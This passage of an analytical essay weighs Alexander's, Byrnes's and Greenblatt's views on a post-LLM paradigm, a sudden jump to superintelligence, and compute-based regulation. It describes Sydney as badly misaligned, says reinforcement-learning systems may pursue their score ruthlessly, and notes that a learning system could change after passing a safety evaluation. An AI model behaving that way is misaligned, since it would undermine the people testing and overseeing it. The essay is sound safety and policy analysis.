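One participant answered the relieved commenter by pointing to the falling price of computation rather than the history of discoveries. The participant estimated the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many more groups will therefore be able to test new learning methods at something like human scale. The same participant put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress on LLMs stalled.

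### Would a new paradigm continue the old curve?

Alexander's second argument would make the date of the next paradigm matter much less. He says that in the past, new paradigms let progress continue once scaling the old one stopped producing results efficiently. LLMs still improve with scale, so the leading companies have little reason to risk replacing them. If scaling stalled, he argues, they would spend a few confused months testing proposals they already had, and one of these would continue progress from the level LLMs had reached, at about the same rate. The best forecast would then be to extend the LLM trend, even if LLMs themselves stopped improving partway along it.

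This depends on a workable proposal being available when companies need it. If one already exists, a few months may be enough, but if nobody has invented it, the wait could be the nine or sixteen years of his other estimate. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a case where no replacement arrived. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, each replacing the last as it reached its limits. The record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted a faster aircraft enough to pay for one. AI companies have much stronger incentives, but that doesn't guarantee a replacement will be ready. A replacement could also change the rate of progress, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

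Byrnes also rejects the idea that AGI must be far off, but he expects a new paradigm to break entirely from the existing trend. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that LLMs lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. People invented farming, science and computers with a brain design that has barely changed since they lived on the savannah. He therefore expects a future AI to learn a new job on its own, without anyone collecting data or building practice tasks for it.

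His estimates concern both the arrival of this paradigm and what would follow. "Superintelligence" here means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

| Question | Byrnes's estimate | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| When will the new paradigm arrive? | Probably in 5 to 25 years | Alexander's medians are 9 and 16 years |
| What hardware would train a human-level system? | About one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer | LLMs need large data centres |
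| How much training compute would it use? | A thousandth of what LLMs used in 2022 | GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| How much research separates the first impressive results from superintelligence? | 0 to 30 person-years | *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, has millions |
| How long would that research take? | 0 to 2 years | |

Byrnes and Alexander therefore disagree less about when a new paradigm will arrive than about what will happen next. Alexander expects it to continue the existing trend, while Byrnes expects it to look unimpressive beside LLMs until shortly before it overtakes everything.

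Byrnes expects a sudden jump mainly because he thinks LLMs get human knowledge early, by imitation, and are then hard to push much further. A system that doesn't imitate has to build its understanding from nothing, so most of the work comes before its abilities impress anyone. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person was hard, but making it superhuman then took little more work. Developers could also run a human-level system faster, enlarge it or make many copies that share what they learn, so his argument doesn't depend on the system redesigning itself.

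The hardware estimate is the least secure. Byrnes doesn't defend it in the essay, and says it rests on his opinions about what the brain computes. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP. A gaming GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would take more than six years to do that much. Ten data-centre chips, each about ten times as fast, would take a little over three weeks. Byrnes says researchers would probably use something like ten such chips, so the calculation doesn't undermine his overall forecast, but "one gaming GPU" is best read as a claim that the hardware would be cheap and easy to get.

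### Mixing paradigms

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that developers can combine almost any new method with imitation. They would take an early, inefficient version of an algorithm that learns everything from scratch, train it on the best human data or attach it to an LLM, and sell it as soon as it was useful rather than wait until it was perfect. Greenblatt expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody with a much larger cluster would train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

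Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. When Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas an LLM in pre-training learns to say the same thing in the same situation. A brain that imitated automatically like this might learn less well. Greenblatt answers that the new algorithm need not copy people as an LLM does, so long as developers can get some benefit from human data. This seems right, since people learn a great deal from one another and developers would have every reason to look for a way to use that data.

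Greenblatt also questioned the AlphaZero comparison. In one training run, a related program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human Go player to somewhat better than the best in 25 hours. But he estimated that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers tuned the program for each compute budget. Earlier chess and Go programs had taken many years to pass through the human range. A 300-fold increase would slow down someone with one GPU, but a large AI company could supply it at once.

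Another participant argued that because evolution improves a design in small steps that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm might consist of twenty separate innovations. Researchers who found a few of them would have something partly useful, and might need years to find the rest. Another reply was that people who copy a machine may discover its parts in a different order from the one in which they were developed. A modern steam engine developed from simpler engines that worked, but someone who takes one apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

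Byrnes accepts that partial versions of the new algorithm will exist, but he claims that nobody will find them impressive because LLMs can already do more. This makes his claim easier to defend but less informative about the algorithm itself. As LLMs improve, the new algorithm must do more to attract attention, which shortens the time between its first impressive result and superintelligence. That time could be short even if the research took decades.

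LLMs may also affect how soon anyone finds the new method. In 2025 Byrnes expected them to help about as much as other research tools, such as search engines. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had solved despite a million-dollar prize, to explain how a simple idea might escape notice for a long time. The proof that Alpöge found with Claude makes it harder to regard LLMs as ordinary research tools. It also somewhat supports Alexander's view that AI will speed up the search, at least where researchers can test an idea easily.

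One participant in the discussion gave a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 data-centre chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of every larger group. This scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's, which allows up to two years. The same participant gave about a 10% chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Someone can therefore reject the most extreme version of Byrnes's scenario and still take sudden change seriously.

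### Aeroplanes and rockets

In the 2026 interview with Byrnes, Liron Shapira compared current AI to air travel and the next paradigm to space travel. Wings need air to push against, so even the best aeroplane stays in the atmosphere, while a rocket carries its own propellant and can reach other planets. He thought we were in a golden age of atmospheric flight, in which AI was useful but not yet dangerous in the way he feared.

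Byrnes liked the comparison and added that expertise in aeroplanes doesn't necessarily help anyone build rockets, and progress on rockets doesn't necessarily improve aeroplanes. An airline has no use for a new heat-resistant spacecraft tile, for example. He worries that people similarly dismiss research on other kinds of AI because it doesn't make LLMs work better.

Alexander's chart of speed records and Shapira's rocket suggest different forecasts. The chart uses one measure, speed, to show how each new engine improves on the last, but a rocket can do something that no score for aeroplanes would reveal. The comparison doesn't show which kind of change AI will undergo, and it exaggerates the difference between rockets and aeroplanes, which share materials, instruments and methods of testing. It does explain why a long record of safe aeroplane flights would not show that a first rocket was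 safe.

### Is good behaviour in LLMs evidence about other systems?

Shapira said that Claude Code had made him slightly more hopeful because it did long, difficult tasks and then stopped and waited for instructions. He had once expected capable agents to pursue any goal without restraint. Byrnes replied that Claude's apparent niceness was no evidence either way about more powerful future AI.

Byrnes gives his reasons in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). A system that gets its abilities by imitating people will mostly behave within the human range, faults included. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever raises the score, so a system that gets its abilities that way will tend to pursue the score ruthlessly. His example of the first kind is Sydney, Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot. He says it was trained without reinforcement learning, and that it was badly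 misaligned but "had a very human flavor of craziness".

Current models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects the niceness from imitation to be diluted further as developers add reinforcement learning. He estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half of the training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information a model receives. He thinks this small share explains why LLMs are mostly nice and only sometimes ruthless.

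Some commenters thought the amount of information was the wrong measure. A model needs a vast number of facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, and hardly any of them affect its goals. A few hundred lines of code can specify a reinforcement-learning algorithm, so a little information could change a model's goals completely. Byrnes answered that pre-training also shapes goals. A model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat has picked up something like a human goal, and will act on it once it has tools. But he agreed that he could not work out from first principles how fast the niceness would fade.

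This objection weakens the case for trusting LLMs more than it weakens the case for worrying about their successors. If a little reinforcement learning can change a model's goals, one LLM's good behaviour is limited evidence even about the next LLM, which may have the same architecture but be trained differently. The source of the training signal may therefore matter more for safety than whether the system is still a transformer.

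How much evidence carries over also depends on Greenblatt's objection. If developers build the next paradigm's systems around an LLM, or train them heavily on human data, some of what they have learned about keeping models well behaved should still apply. If the systems learn mainly from their own experience, developers can reuse their security measures and some of their tests, but they have little reason to expect the systems to have the same character as LLMs.

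Safety tests would be less reliable for a system that keeps learning than for one with fixed weights, because the learning system could change after the test. Byrnes notes that it might fail to understand something during an evaluation and figure it out later.

He therefore wants researchers to work on safety for the next paradigm before it looks important, because there may be two years or less once it does. He studies how the human brain, which he thinks relies on reinforcement learning and planning, nevertheless produces people who care about one another. If he is wrong about the paradigm, some of this work may be wasted. He also thinks that work on the dangers of LLMs deserves more effort than it gets.

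### Rules based on training compute

A government can set a limit on training compute and require anyone who exceeds it to report the model or have it tested. This is practical while the most capable systems need enormous data centres, because these are few and hard to hide.

A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ to train. A system that needed a thousandth as much would fall below the limit by a factor of 500. Lowering the limit would not help much, because 2 × 10²² FLOP would cost only about $13,000 at the 2025 prices mentioned in the discussion. Byrnes thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. He considers it only slightly helpful for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what they are running.

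A compute rule would be more useful on Greenblatt's account. The first versions of a new paradigm would be inefficient and need large clusters, so the rule would cover them and give regulators some warning. That warning would last only until researchers made the method efficient enough to fall below the limit, which he expects to take more than a year. A compute rule is worth having under either account, but relying on it alone would be risky.

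Byrnes also sees little prospect of regulating the research itself, which is mostly people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He points out that when the United States restricted exports of an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and a court struck down the restrictions. He warns that campaigns against LLMs can help researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful, because those researchers can say that they dislike LLMs too.

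A rule based on capability would apply to any architecture, however little compute it used. But someone would have to know the system existed and test it for the right abilities. On Byrnes's estimates, a small group could go from a result that no regulator would notice to superintelligence before anyone tested its system.
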